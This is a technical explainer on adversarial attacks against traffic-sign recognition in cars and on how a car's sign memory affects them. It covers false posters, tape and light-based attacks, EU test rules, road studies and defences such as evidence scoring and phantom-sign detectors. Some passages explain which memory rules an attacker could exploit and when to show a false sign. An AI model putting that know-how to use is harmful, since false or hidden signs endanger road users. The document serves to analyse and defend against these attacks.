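The best recent evidence that false signs work on production cars comes from DiffSign, an attack that Ma and colleagues described in 2025. It uses an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a detector classifies as a particular sign. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign picture showed a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign.

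The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 cm square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 m away and from several angles. The table shows the share of frames in which YOLO v5, the detector they used to design the attack, reported the false sign.

| False sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

The researchers then tested two production systems from leading car brands on a sunny afternoon. One of the cars could not recognize STOP signs, so they mainly used the 5 km/h limit, and they added a "Children Crossing" warning on another car. They placed the posters straight ahead or to the side and drove past ten times in each scenario, clearing the car's memory between passes. A passenger in the back watched the displays, which showed the false sign in 97% of passes.

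Ma and colleagues do not state the number of scenarios. If the 97% result came from 29 successes in 30 passes, for example, the true rate would be at least 85% with 95% confidence, but only for the same cars, posters and weather. Two systems are too few to determine how common the weakness is, as the researchers acknowledge.

The result is weak evidence about the effect of memory, because even a car with a very short memory will accept a false speed limit that fools its detector in 98% of frames. Memory should make a much larger difference to the false STOP sign at night, which fooled the detector in 47.8% of frames. With five independent chances at that rate, SysAA gives a success rate of 96%. Ma and colleagues argue that memory could raise the night-time rate to 100%, but their production tests included neither STOP signs nor night driving.

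Memory helps explain why this 97% is so much higher than the result of the earlier test of hiding attacks, in which only 2 of 30 combinations of pattern, car and sign worked. But the attacks also differed greatly in how well they transferred to other detectors. DiffSign's false STOP sign fooled six detectors it was not designed for in about 90% of frames on average, and in 64% for the most resistant, YOLO v4. The older patterns in the hiding test probably transferred much less well. A fair comparison would use hiding and appearing patterns made by the same method, on the same cars.

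### An attack that fooled the detector but not the car

Ma and colleagues also ran a driving simulation in which an attack succeeded if the car stopped for a false STOP sign. They repeated each case ten times from random starting positions. DiffSign stopped the car every time. The older SIB attack and two versions of NDD, an earlier attack based on an image generator, never did.

SIB's false sign nearly always fooled its target detector, YOLO v3, in digital tests, but the attack failed because the sign worked only at short range. In outdoor video, YOLO v3 detected the SIB sign from only about 15 m away, whereas it detected DiffSign from as far as 30 m, even though DiffSign was made for a different detector.

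If the example car first detects the false sign 15 m away and needs four frames to accept it, it has 13 m left. Stopping from 30 mph in that distance requires braking at 6.9 m/s², more than the hard braking rate of 6 m/s². From 25 mph, the car would need only about 10 m and could stop. SIB's result might therefore be much higher than 0% at a lower speed, but Ma and colleagues do not give the speed they used.

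More memory would not have helped SIB, because its 15 m range left the car too little distance to stop. The same range would have been ample for a speed limit or a dashboard symbol. In a test, a car that does not stop for a false sign may therefore still have responded to it, by displaying the sign or by starting to brake and then releasing the brakes.

### Recalculating older attacks with memory

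Wang and colleagues applied their system-level formulas to SIB, which has a hiding and an appearing version. As with RP2, the system-level figures are averages over several speeds and storage times.

| Setting | Hiding, frame level | Hiding, system level | Appearing, system level |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 87.1% | 45.1% | 87.6% |
| Transfer, average of six detectors | 38.9% | 12.4% | 64.2% |

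The hiding attack succeeded in more frames than the appearing attack in both settings, and its white-box success rate was about three times as high. The appearing attack is stronger when the car's memory is taken into account. In the white-box setting, it works in about 29% of frames, but the car stores the false sign in memory in an estimated 87.6% of approaches.

That estimate depends heavily on the storage time. If the attack worked in 29% of frames at every distance, the formula would give 60% for a car at 25 mph that needs one second to store a sign, and 97% if it needs a quarter of a second. Correlation between neighbouring chances would lower both figures.

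The transfer figure of 64.2% is even less certain. Ma and colleagues measured an average of 5.4% for SIB's false sign on other detectors, which would give only 24% with five independent chances. The two teams used different copies of the attack, different detectors and different test images, so neither number is a good prediction for a particular car. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on their four production cars, so the predicted advantage of a weak appearing attack remains unconfirmed on the systems the formulas describe.

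Wang and colleagues also examined the nested design, which SIB introduced to make a false sign work over a wider range of distances. It places a small pattern for short range inside a larger one for long range. Adding it to the appearing version of the RP2 attack raised the average frame-level rate by 22 percentage points, from below 70% to above 80%, but raised SysAA by only about 2 points, from 98.2% to 100%. They conclude that such refinements have little practical value once a car has memory.

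That conclusion is reasonable for a false symbol on the dashboard. It is much weaker for a false stop, because SysAA also counts chances that come too late for the car to brake. The nested design is meant to add detections at long range, where the car has to detect a false STOP sign if it is to brake in time.

### When a later reading replaces an earlier one

If a misclassification attack works at some distances and fails at others, the car collects conflicting readings of one sign, and its memory needs a rule for which to keep. Wang and colleagues distinguish two rules but leave testing them to future work. If the car keeps its earliest reading, the attack has to work at the farthest distance at which the car reads the sign. If each new reading replaces the last, then for a speed limit the attack has to work at the nearest such distance.

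Take a real 35 mph sign that an attacker has altered so that the car sometimes reads it as 85. The attack works well at long range and poorly close up. The car has five chances to read the sign, and at each it reads either 35 or 85:

| Chance | 1 (farthest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (nearest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of reading 85 | 90% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 10% |

The next table shows how often the car would display 85 as it passed the sign. The last column reverses the probabilities, for an attack that works best close up. For comparison, the table includes a majority vote, calculated by assuming that the readings are independent.

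| Rule | Works best at long range | Works best close up |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first reading | 90% | 10% |
| Replace with the latest reading | 10% | 90% |
| Take the majority of all five | 50% | 50% |

The average success rate is 50% in every case, so it cannot predict on its own what the driver will see. For these rates, SysHA, the probability that the attack works at every chance, is 0.7%, and SysAA, the probability that it works at least once, is 99.3%. None of the three rules depends on either probability, so these metrics cannot predict what the driver will see either.

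Fine alterations may work only close up, where the camera can resolve them, as did the pattern Wu and colleagues tested on a STOP sign. Coarser changes may work better at long range, where digits cover few pixels and are easy to confuse. A system that keeps its first reading also preserves long-range mistakes made without any attack, as Edge-TSR did when it locked labels without a vote.

The reading taken closest to a STOP sign often comes too late for the car to stop in time. Suppose a car that always uses the latest reading recognizes a STOP sign at 35 m, misreads it as a speed limit from 30 m to 10 m, and then reads it correctly again. At 30 mph, the car would by then be too close to stop in time, even though its dashboard would show the right symbol before the stop line. Wang and colleagues add that a driver might see the correct and incorrect signs alternately or together, so researchers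 would first have to define what counts as a successful attack.

### Altered signs on real cars

In the best-known case of an altered speed limit, the security company McAfee reported in 2020 that a short strip of black tape on the "3" of a 35 mph sign made two 2016 Tesla models read it as 85. The cars used an older Mobileye camera system, and their cruise control could set its speed from the sign. In the demonstration, the car began to accelerate towards the false limit. Newer versions of the camera did not make this mistake.

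The tape was in view for the whole approach. If a car misreads such a sign at every distance, neither rule helps, because the first and last readings are both wrong. Memory could keep the false limit in force until the next sign, although it did not cause the misreading.

The Mobileye 630 tests suggest how a small change to one digit can produce a valid but wrong limit. Nassi and colleagues projected signs with numbers that no real speed limit sign would show. The device ignored most of them, including 27, 43 and 150, but displayed 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. It seems to have matched some of these numbers to limits it was built to recognize instead of rejecting them. A car that stored only the resulting class would have no record that the original reading was unusual.

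Newer attacks alter a sign with light. Tsuruoka and colleagues' retroreflective patches could disrupt every reading of the sign as a car approaches at night. Kühr and colleagues tested an infrared display that rotates in front of the sign and that the attacker can switch on and off remotely.

This control over timing matters because the attacker would need the display only at the start of the approach if the car keeps its first reading, but at the end if it uses the latest one. The method works only on cameras without an infrared filter and, in practice, only at dusk or night, when the exposure is long enough to capture a full rotation.

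### Finding out which rule a car uses

A tester can identify the replacement rule without any adversarial pattern, using two ordinary speed limits on a closed site. The car approaches a sign that switches from 25 mph to 35 mph when the car is 20 m away. If the car displays 25 as it passes, it kept the first reading, and if it displays 35, it used the later one. Repeating the test with the limits reversed shows whether the car is instead choosing the lower or higher number regardless of order.

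Two control runs are necessary. In one, the post shows 25 mph until 20 m and then goes blank, and in the other it is blank until 20 m and then shows 35 mph. The car has to display the correct limit in both; otherwise, the main result may only mean that the car could not read one of the signs. The tester should also move the switching point, for example to 30 m and 10 m. A car that takes a majority vote will change the limit it displays as the balance of readings changes, while a car that always keeps the first or the latest reading will not.

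The software might treat the second limit as a new sign on the same post and store both. A video of the dashboard would show this if the two limits appeared together or in quick succession. If the software does store both, an attacker could add a false limit to a real sign without having to suppress the correct reading.

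## Measuring wrong and outdated signs in normal driving

A car can also show a wrong speed limit when nobody is attacking it. Its memory may correct or prolong the error, depending on the cause. A tester who only counts wrong displays therefore cannot tell whether the car keeps limits for too long or not long enough.

### Causes of a wrong limit

In this table, a longer memory means that the car keeps a limit in force for longer after passing its sign.

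| Cause | Effect of a longer memory | Evidence in a drive log |
|---|---|---|
| The camera missed a sign | Harmful, because the old limit stays on display | The video shows a readable sign, but the software has too few detections to confirm it |
| The car applied a sign for a slip road or side road | Harmful | The display changes near a junction, to the limit on the other road's sign |
| The car read a speed sticker on the back of a lorry | Harmful | The supposed sign moves along the road with the lorry |
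| The car kept a correct limit too long | Harmful | The true limit changes, for example at a turn, with no sign in view and no change on the display |
| The car did not clear a temporary limit | Harmful | The display is right in the roadworks and stays the same beyond them |
| The map is out of date | Helpful, because the sign overrides the map for longer | The display changes to the map's limit with no sign nearby |
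| The car dropped a correct limit too soon | Helpful | The display goes blank after a fixed time or distance, or when the driver signals |

The harm from a missed sign depends on the sign. If the car misses the start of a 50 km/h zone on an 80 km/h road, it displays 80 where the driver should slow down. If it misses the end of the zone, it displays a limit that is too low, which is mostly a nuisance unless the cruise control holds the car to it in fast traffic. A longer memory during the approach would help in both cases, because the tracker could collect scattered detections of the new sign. Engineers can lengthen this memory without making the car keep old limits for longer.

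A car that remembers where signs are can more easily reject speed-limit stickers on lorries. If the car applies a limit only when it passes the sign's position, a sticker has no effect until the car overtakes the lorry. Waiting for more detections would not help, since a car can follow the same lorry for many minutes.

Owners describe several of these errors on a forum for MG's electric cars. In the thread *ACC*, a driver estimates that the display was wrong two-thirds of the time on one evening drive, mainly because the car picked up signs from side roads. A driver in *Speed Limit Recognition Issues* complains that signalling or slowing at a junction erases a limit the car has just read. In *Speed limit recognition is dodgy*, a former Mini owner recalls that the Mini went back to old map data after a time without signs, on roads where the limit had since dropped from 60 mph to 40, 30 or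 20. A longer memory would have worsened the side-road errors and reduced the other two. These are individual recollections, so they don't show how common each error is.

### Finding the cause in a drive log

A useful log includes video of the road and dashboard, the car's position, speed and turn signals, and the map's speed limit for each stretch of road. A tester with access to the software can also log which signs the car detects and which it has stored.

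The tester should start from the moment the display became wrong. If the display changed at that moment, the tester looks back through the video for a sign with the displayed number. The sign may be beside another road or stuck to a vehicle. If the only sign in view has a different number, the car probably misread it. If there is no sign, the wrong number most likely came from the map.

If the true limit changed but the display did not, the tester checks whether there was a readable sign at that point. If there wasn't, the car kept the old limit too long. Otherwise, the camera may have missed the sign, or the software may have detected it but classified it as not applicable. The tester needs the car's internal data to distinguish these last two cases, unless the car also shows detected signs on its screen.

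Repeat drives can help identify the cause of an error when the video is not enough. A map error should recur at the same point on every pass, in any light and traffic. A camera that missed a sign because of glare or a passing lorry will usually detect it on another day. Driving the same stretch at two speeds shows whether a map or a timer changes the display. With a one-minute timer, the displayed limit disappears 500 m after the sign at 30 km/h and 1 km after it at 60 km/h, whereas a map changes the display at the same place both times.

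### How far a car drives under an outdated limit

The cost of a missed end-of-limit sign depends on the rule for deleting limits. Let a be the length of the zone, g the distance from its end to the next sign that the car reads, and D the distance from the start of the zone at which the car would delete the limit by itself. If D is greater than a,

distance under the wrong limit = the smaller of g and D − a.

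If D is less than a, the car never shows the outdated limit, but it shows no limit for the last a − D of the zone.

In this example, an 80 km/h road has a temporary 50 km/h zone, and no sign inside the zone repeats the limit. The camera misses the sign at the end of the zone, and the next sign is 10 km further on. The driver sees every sign and drives at the true limit. The table gives results for a short and a long zone.

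| The car deletes the limit | 2 km zone: wrong limit afterwards | 2 km zone: no limit shown inside | 8 km zone: wrong limit afterwards | 8 km zone: no limit shown inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the next sign | 10 km | 0 | 10 km | 0 |
| 1 minute after the sign | 0 | 1.2 km | 0 | 7.2 km |
| 5 minutes after the sign | 3.5 km | 0 | 0 | 3.8 km |
| 3 km after the sign | 1 km | 0 | 0 | 5 km |
| At a turn, here 4 km after the zone | 4 km | 0 | 4 km | 0 |
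| When the car is 30 km/h over the limit | 0.15 km | 0 | 0.15 km | 0 |

No single timer or distance suits both zones. The rule in the last row, a simplified version of one Mazda uses, looks best because it deletes the old limit after the driver sees the end of the zone and speeds up (here at 1 m/s²). It fails if cruise control holds the car at the displayed 50, and it deletes a correct limit if the driver is speeding.

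Signs that repeat the limit inside the zone restart a timer, which keeps the display from going blank but leaves the wrong limit showing for longer after the zone ends. With a repeat sign 500 m before the end of the zone, the wrong limit stays on display for 5.9 km under the five-minute rule, instead of 3.5 km.

The blank stretches occur on every trip, but the wrong limit appears only when the camera misses the end sign. If the camera misses one end sign in ten, a car that waits for the next sign drives an average of 1 km per trip under a wrong limit in the 8 km zone example, while a car with the five-minute timer drives 3.8 km with no limit displayed. The timer is the better choice only if a kilometre with a wrong limit is at least 3.8 times as bad as a kilometre with none.

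### What the European rules measure

The European Commission's regulation on intelligent speed assistance covers end-of-limit signs as well as signs that set a limit. The system must determine the new limit no later than 2.0 seconds after a reference point on the car passes the sign, or within 10 m at speeds below 20 km/h. This requirement applies only if the sign is undamaged, uncovered and clearly visible for at least one second, with no blinding sun or bad weather. A car that misses an end-of-limit sign because a lorry blocks the view may therefore still comply.

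In the approval tests, the car drives past at least three signs that show a limit and at least three that imply one, such as a struck-through number. The car passes if the right limit appears in time. A car that stopped showing the limit ten seconds later would also pass, so these tests are a poor measure of memory.

A separate drive on public roads checks whether the limit stays correct. It normally covers 400 km, with at least a quarter of the distance on each of three road types (urban roads, other ordinary roads, and motorways or similar) and at least 15% in darkness. Accuracy is

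distance with the correct limit / total distance × 100%,

and the car needs at least 90% overall and 80% on each road type.

A short zone has little effect on the score in this formula. Suppose the route includes 100 km of urban roads, divided into 200 zones of 500 m. A car could be wrong throughout 40 of those zones, or 20 km, and still score 80% on urban roads. If it made no mistakes elsewhere, it would score 95% overall and pass.

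The formula also gives no credit for a blank display. When the system has no limit to show, it must signal this to the driver, and it must put a question mark beside any limit that it merely assumes. Although this helps the driver, a kilometre without a determined limit lowers the accuracy score as much as a kilometre with a wrong one. In the 8 km example, keeping the limit until the next sign would make 1 km per trip count as inaccurate, compared with 3.8 km for the five-minute timer. The test therefore favours long memory, even though the display and accuracy requirements set no time or distance for keeping or deleting a limit.

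Manufacturers of cars that rely on maps must offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. A compliant car's map can therefore be many months out of date.

A 2023 amendment left these display and accuracy requirements unchanged. The European Commission's *Berichtigung der Delegierten Verordnung (EU) 2021/1958 der Kommission* (2025) corrected the German text, which had required the display only up to 5 km/h instead of from 5 km/h upwards. It changed nothing about memory. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the parent law to simplify technical requirements and tests for motor vehicles, so a manufacturer should check the current text before relying on these figures.

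### Thatcham's road study

In June 2026, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, published a study that scored cars at each change of speed limit as well as by distance. It tested three cars on UK roads and ignored delays of up to two seconds. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* gives the results for the worst car, an MG ZS, and the best, a BMW i5.

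| Measure | MG ZS | BMW i5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by distance | 91.3% | 98.39% |
| Correct by limit change | 74.3% | 90.3% |

The MG was therefore wrong at about one change in four, yet it scored above the European threshold of 90% by distance. The gap between the cars is too large to be due to chance. Even with only 200 limit changes per car, the margins of error would be about 6 and 4 percentage points, while the difference is 16. Thatcham estimates that the three systems make up 10% of those in new cars, so the results are weak evidence about the other 90%.

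The published results do not separate misreading from outdated memory, but comparing the two measures helps narrow down the cause. The MG was wrong at 25.7% of changes and over 8.7% of the distance. These shares would have been equal if each error had lasted until the next change and errors had been equally common in long and short zones. But the average error covered only about a third of the length of an average zone for the MG, and a sixth for the BMW. Either the cars usually corrected the limit partway through a zone, or most errors fell in short zones, so outdated limits that lasted through long zones cannot have been the main problem.

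Some of the errors could not have been earlier public limits that the car remembered correctly. All three cars at times displayed 5, 10, 15 or 100 mph, none of which is a legal limit in the UK, according to Thatcham. These numbers could have come from misread signs, signs on private land or faulty map data. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, notes that the hybrid MG ZS combines map data with camera input, so a wrong display alone does not show whether the map data or the camera input was wrong.

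*Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that Thatcham engineer Yousif Al-Ani recommends filtering out speed limits that do not exist in a country. This is an easy fix for the strangest errors, and it matters most where cruise control follows the displayed limit. The car could still show a 30 limit read from a side road, or a 50 limit that ended several kilometres earlier.

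Thatcham wants regulators to add scoring by limit change to the approval test. This would reveal errors in short zones, which the distance formula hides. On its own, though, it would be a poor test of memory, because it gives the same penalty to an error that lasts 100 m and one that lasts 10 km, and it could miss a car that reads a sign correctly but loses the limit halfway through the zone. To test memory, a tester needs both scores and should also record how long each error lasted and how it ended.

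### A sign the car read but did not apply

In a Belgian test in July 2026, a Tesla's screen showed that the car had recognized 30 km/h signs at the roadside, but it often gave the speed limit as 50. Anyone who watched only the speed limit display would think the car had missed the signs. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the test. Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested Tesla's supervised driving system over three days and about 400 km. The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h.

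The detector was evidently working, so the error arose after detection. The software may have given a map priority over the sign, treated the sign as not applying to the car's road, or accepted the 30 and then dropped it. A longer memory would help only if the software had dropped the 30. This could happen in a 30 km/h zone covering a whole network of streets, where a car that deletes its limit at every turn would lose the 30 while still inside the zone. A tester could check by filming the display as the car passes the sign and drives on. If the displayed limit changes to 30 and later returns to 50, the software dropped it, and if it never changes, memory is not the cause.

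Tesla did not respond to Reuters. In a study it had released earlier, the company said that cars using the system do not speed excessively and match the surrounding traffic, but this does not explain the wrong display. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW, which approved the system in April 2026, said it would consider the Belgian report as part of its monitoring.

### A crash after software discarded an object's history

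The best-documented harm from too little memory involves a pedestrian rather than a sign. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in automated mode struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. It then had to predict the path without knowing how the object had been moving.

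| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
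| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road, but nearly every time the software reclassified her, it treated her as stationary again. At about 45 mph, and within the system's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, the car needed roughly 42 m to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The software detected her 3.5 seconds before it had to start braking, but it did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

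A better memory might not have prevented the crash. The software predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. When it finally detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down at a phone. The NTSB also criticized Uber's safety culture and its oversight of operators. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when the object's classification changes.

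A sign does not move, so a sign tracker that made the same mistake would lose its count of detections instead. Suppose the car reads a distant sign as 30 or 80 at random, with equal chance in each frame, and needs four detections in a row to confirm it. If every change of reading starts a new track, the car needs 15 frames on average to get four identical readings in a row. If it keeps one track for the sign and stores the readings separately, it can confirm after four frames that there is a sign, and keep collecting evidence about the number as it approaches.

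## Choosing rules to accept, keep and delete a sign

The right memory rules for a sign depend on what each mistake would cost. Four mistakes matter most:

| Mistake | Possible harm | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The car misses a STOP sign | Collision at the junction | An attentive driver |
| The car brakes for a false STOP sign on a fast road | Rear-end collision | The reactions of both drivers |
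| The car accepts a limit that is too high | Speeding, perhaps past a school | The driver, unless cruise control follows the limit |
| The car accepts a limit that is too low | Sudden slowing in fast traffic | A legal cap on automatic slowing in Europe, and the accelerator pedal |

Under the European Commission's regulation on speed assistance, speed control may slow a car at no more than 3 m/s², and the driver can override it with the accelerator. If the driver takes two seconds to react, a false 5 km/h limit reduces the car's speed by up to 22 km/h. Hard braking at 6 m/s² for a false STOP sign would reduce it by 43 km/h in the same two seconds. According to *bAdvertisement*, a false no-entry sign could make a car brake suddenly or send traffic onto other roads.

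Speed limits also allow a delay for checking that STOP signs do not. After the 2.0 seconds allowed for determining a limit, speed control has another 1.5 seconds before it must act. At 110 km/h, the car travels 107 m in those 3.5 seconds. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) gives cruise control five seconds to adopt a new limit, and the car may ask the driver to confirm it first.

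### Evidence needed to accept a sign

A car can weigh the evidence for each possible sign with a score, the natural logarithm of the odds that the sign is real. A score of 0 means even odds, and 4.6 means 99 to 1. Robots use the same method to map obstacles. In the mapping software *OHM* (2022), each sensor reading adds to an object's score the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of that reading if the object is there divided by its probability if the object is not.

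Suppose a detector finds a real sign in 90% of frames, and reports a false one in 1% of frames at a spot with no sign. Then

a detection adds ln(0.90 / 0.01) = 4.5

a miss in clear view subtracts ln(0.99 / 0.10) = 2.3.

If one in a thousand such spots has a STOP sign, the score starts at −6.9. It rises to −2.4 after one detection and to 2.1 after two.

The car should act when ignoring the sign would cost more on average than obeying it, which is when

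score > ln(cost of obeying a false sign / cost of missing a real one).

The table applies this to two roads, with invented odds and costs.

| Road | Odds of a STOP sign | Starting score | Cost of a false stop compared with a missed sign | Score needed | Detections needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town street | 1 in 1,000 | −6.9 | Equal | 0 | 2 |
| Motorway | 1 in 1,000,000 | −13.8 | 100 times as high | 4.6 | 5 |

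Five detections take a quarter of a second at 20 frames a second, which seems too little evidence for an emergency stop on a motorway. The calculation overstates certainty because it assumes neighbouring frames are independent evidence.

One remedy is to count a new detection only when the sign looks at least 10% larger than it did at the last counted detection. A stationary car would then count a sign only once, however long the sign stayed in view. If a billboard 100 m ahead of a car on a motorway showed a STOP sign for half a second, the car would count two detections instead of ten.

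This caution shortens the range at which the car can respond. A car at 110 km/h needs 78 m to stop with hard braking, so it has to first detect the sign from 114 m away to count five detections in time. Even this rule would not reject a printed poster, which stays in view and looks larger throughout the approach, just as a real sign does, so the car needs a different kind of evidence to reject one.

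### How long to keep it

A car should keep a STOP sign, or a speed limit it has not yet reached, in memory until most of the car has passed the sign's position. A timer would only risk deleting the sign while the car waits in a queue. When a parked car restarts, it can reasonably delete any stored sign that its camera should be able to see again, in case a road crew removed the sign while the car was parked. It should keep any sign that is too close for the camera to see.

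The last section showed that no single timer or distance for deleting a limit suits both short and long zones. Instead of deleting the limit after a few kilometres without a new sign, the software could keep displaying the number and add the question mark that the European rules require beside an assumed limit. Cruise control should then stop using the limit to speed up. The drawback for the manufacturer is that the approval test gives no credit for an assumed limit.

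### What may replace it

Unless a sign is electronic, its number stays the same as the car approaches, so if readings conflict, some of them are wrong. The software should weight each reading by its reliability at that distance. Suppose it must choose between 35 and 85, and its readings are right 70% of the time at long range and 99% of the time close up. A distant reading gets a weight of ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 and a close one gets ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.6. One close reading of 35 therefore outweighs five distant readings of 85, which total 4.2.

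An attack that works best close up would defeat this rule. Where setting the limit too high is worse than setting it too low, the car can raise its limit only if the distant and close readings agree, and otherwise use the lower number. For a STOP sign, the car has to brake before it gets the most reliable readings. Once it starts to slow down, it should replace "STOP" with another class only if the new class leads by a clear margin.

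A speed limit from a map should not replace one that the car has just read from a sign. The recitals to the European regulation, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021), give real numerical signs precedence over any other information in the vehicle. They also acknowledge that signs can be vandalised, manipulated or misplaced, so the car still needs a way to check that a sign is genuine.

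A conditional limit should not replace the ordinary one either. If the car cannot tell whether a limit for wet roads applies, Euro NCAP requires it to indicate both limits, so the software has to store both.

### What deletes it

The car deletes a sign when it passes the sign or turns off the road. It is harder to decide when missed detections should make the car delete a sign that is still ahead.

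With the scores above, a sign detected for two seconds would reach a score of 173. It would then take 76 clear misses, or 3.8 seconds, to bring the score below zero. Robot maps have the same problem. *Online Mapping and Motion Planning under Uncertainty for Safe Navigation* (2020) explains that changing a stored state takes as many observations as were used to build it. Capping the score shortens this delay, and *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026) describes such caps as standard in robotics. With a cap of 9, four clear misses bring any sign's score below zero.

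This quickly removes a brief false sign. Suppose a billboard shows a car in town a STOP sign for half a second (ten frames). The car accepts the sign at the second detection and deletes it four frames after the image disappears, so it brakes for about 0.6 seconds and loses 8 mph. A location memory that ignored misses would bring the car to a complete stop.

The same rule lets a hiding attack erase a real sign. The score falls on average whenever the detector misses the sign in more than 66% of frames, compared with the 98% needed against a tracker with R = 60. The pattern that Wu and colleagues put on a STOP sign had no effect from 20 to 12 m but hid the sign completely between 8 and 4 m. A car at 30 mph records six frames between 8 and 4 m, and more if it is braking, so it would delete the sign while stopping for it.

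A fixed penalty for each miss is also wrong at most distances. The table uses the rates at which YOLO v3 detected an ordinary STOP sign, except at close range, where it uses 99% instead of the measured 100%.

| Distance | Real sign detected in | A detection adds | A miss subtracts | Misses that delete a sign at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 12% of frames | 2.5 | 0.12 | 77 |
| 20–25 m | 80% | 4.4 | 1.6 | 6 |
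| Under 20 m | 99% | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2 |

Adjusting the penalty keeps the car from deleting a distant sign that it can barely detect. But it makes the car more vulnerable close up, where two misses would now be enough to delete a sign.

The calculation fails here because it considers only two possibilities, an ordinary sign or no sign. Ten detections followed by ten misses could come from a projected sign that has gone out or from a real sign with a pattern that hides it from the detector at close range, and counting cannot distinguish the two. A sudden run of clear misses close to a sign should therefore make the car check again, for example with Wu and colleagues' randomly varied detectors or with a laser that measures whether a plate is still there. During that check, the car should keep braking in town but release the brakes on a motorway.

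Misses should count only when the car has a clear view of where the sign should be. *Online Object-Oriented Semantic Mapping and Map Updating* (2020) describes a similar rule for a robot, which counts a miss only if the object should be in its field of view. The robot deletes an object if it has had at least ten such chances to see it and detected it in less than a quarter of them. The full rule also includes a weighting factor. A car also has to allow for traffic, for instance by checking whether a closer vehicle covers the sign's expected position in the picture.

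A system can go further and ignore misses altogether. In the sonar map of *Odometry-Aided Real-Time Mapping for Underwater Robots Using Forward-Looking Sonar* (2026), a cell with no new echo keeps its score. On a road, this rule would protect a real STOP sign from every late hiding attack, but it would also keep every false sign until the car had passed it.

### Checks that add independent evidence

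If a false sign fools a detector in every frame, collecting more frames from that detector will not reveal the error. The car has to check the sign against other information, such as its surroundings, its physical size, a map or data from another sensor.

**Context, surface and light.** *Phantom of the ADAS* describes GhostBusters, a set of four small neural networks that separately evaluate a sign's surroundings, surface, light and apparent depth. A final network combines their results. GhostBusters identified 99.4% of projected signs in the test images and rejected no real ones. It took about 1.2 milliseconds per sign and reduced the success rate of projected signs against seven detectors from 81–99.7% to 0.01%.

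These are the best results of any check discussed here, but they come from night-time images of projections. A printed poster in daylight has a smooth surface and emits no light, so only the context check has an obvious way to detect it. The true rate of rejecting real signs may also be higher than the measured zero. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, a rate of 1 in 1,700 would still be possible.

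GhostBusters is at particular risk of rejecting real signs that are temporary. A network trained on ordinary signposts may reject a sign on a trailer or a low stand, and the light check may misclassify an electronic speed limit sign as a projection. The training images therefore need to include both kinds of sign.

**Size and motion.** For a genuine sign of known size, the distance calculated from its apparent size should match the distance calculated from its movement across the picture. The Mobileye 630 accepted signs that were only 16 cm across. At 10 m, such a sign looks as large as a 75 cm sign at 47 m, so software expecting a 75 cm sign would calculate 47 m from its size but 10 m from its movement. The check needs little computation, and it works for temporary signs if the software knows their standard sizes. It would not reject a full-size poster of a sign.

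Checking that detections are consistent over time removes random errors much better than deliberate ones. Random errors seldom recur at the same place, but a poster produces detections at one place in every frame. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) simulates cars that scatter false signs at random and combine detections less than 2 m apart, so its simulation cannot show that a system would reject a poster.

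*Extended Existence Probability Using Digital Maps for Object Verification* (2020) used map data to adjust the probability that a tracked road user was real, which removed false tracks while keeping true ones. The same idea would work for signs. If a map lists 95% of permanent signs and a false sign never coincides with a listed one, a missing map entry subtracts 3.0 from the score, which is less than one detection adds. If an old map lists only 80% of signs, a missing entry should subtract 1.6.

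No stored map lists a sign that a road crew put up this morning, so a missing entry should not count against a temporary sign. The European approval tests are meant to confirm that cars recognise temporary signs at roadworks. Live reports could help, and Euro NCAP awards points to cars that receive warnings of construction zones. But if the car exempts anything that looks temporary from the map check, an attacker can make a false sign look temporary.

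A map also helps against hiding attacks, because it can include a STOP sign that the camera never detects. But if the map lists a sign and the camera detects none, the cause could be an attack or an outdated map. The car can warn the driver and slow down gently while it looks for other evidence, such as a stop line.

Maps may become less reliable as a car ages. The European rules require accurate speed limits for at least 14 years, but free map updates for only seven. Euro NCAP gives one point for wireless updates at least every three months and two for continuously streamed speed limits. The other checks here do not depend on the map's age.

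**Other sensors.** Laser ranging can show whether there is a solid plate where the camera sees a sign. This would expose a sign projected onto the road surface, but not one on a billboard, which is also solid. The strength of the reflection may be more useful, since real signs are retroreflective and ordinary paper is not. But an attacker could buy retroreflective material, and none of the studies here tested the idea on false signs.

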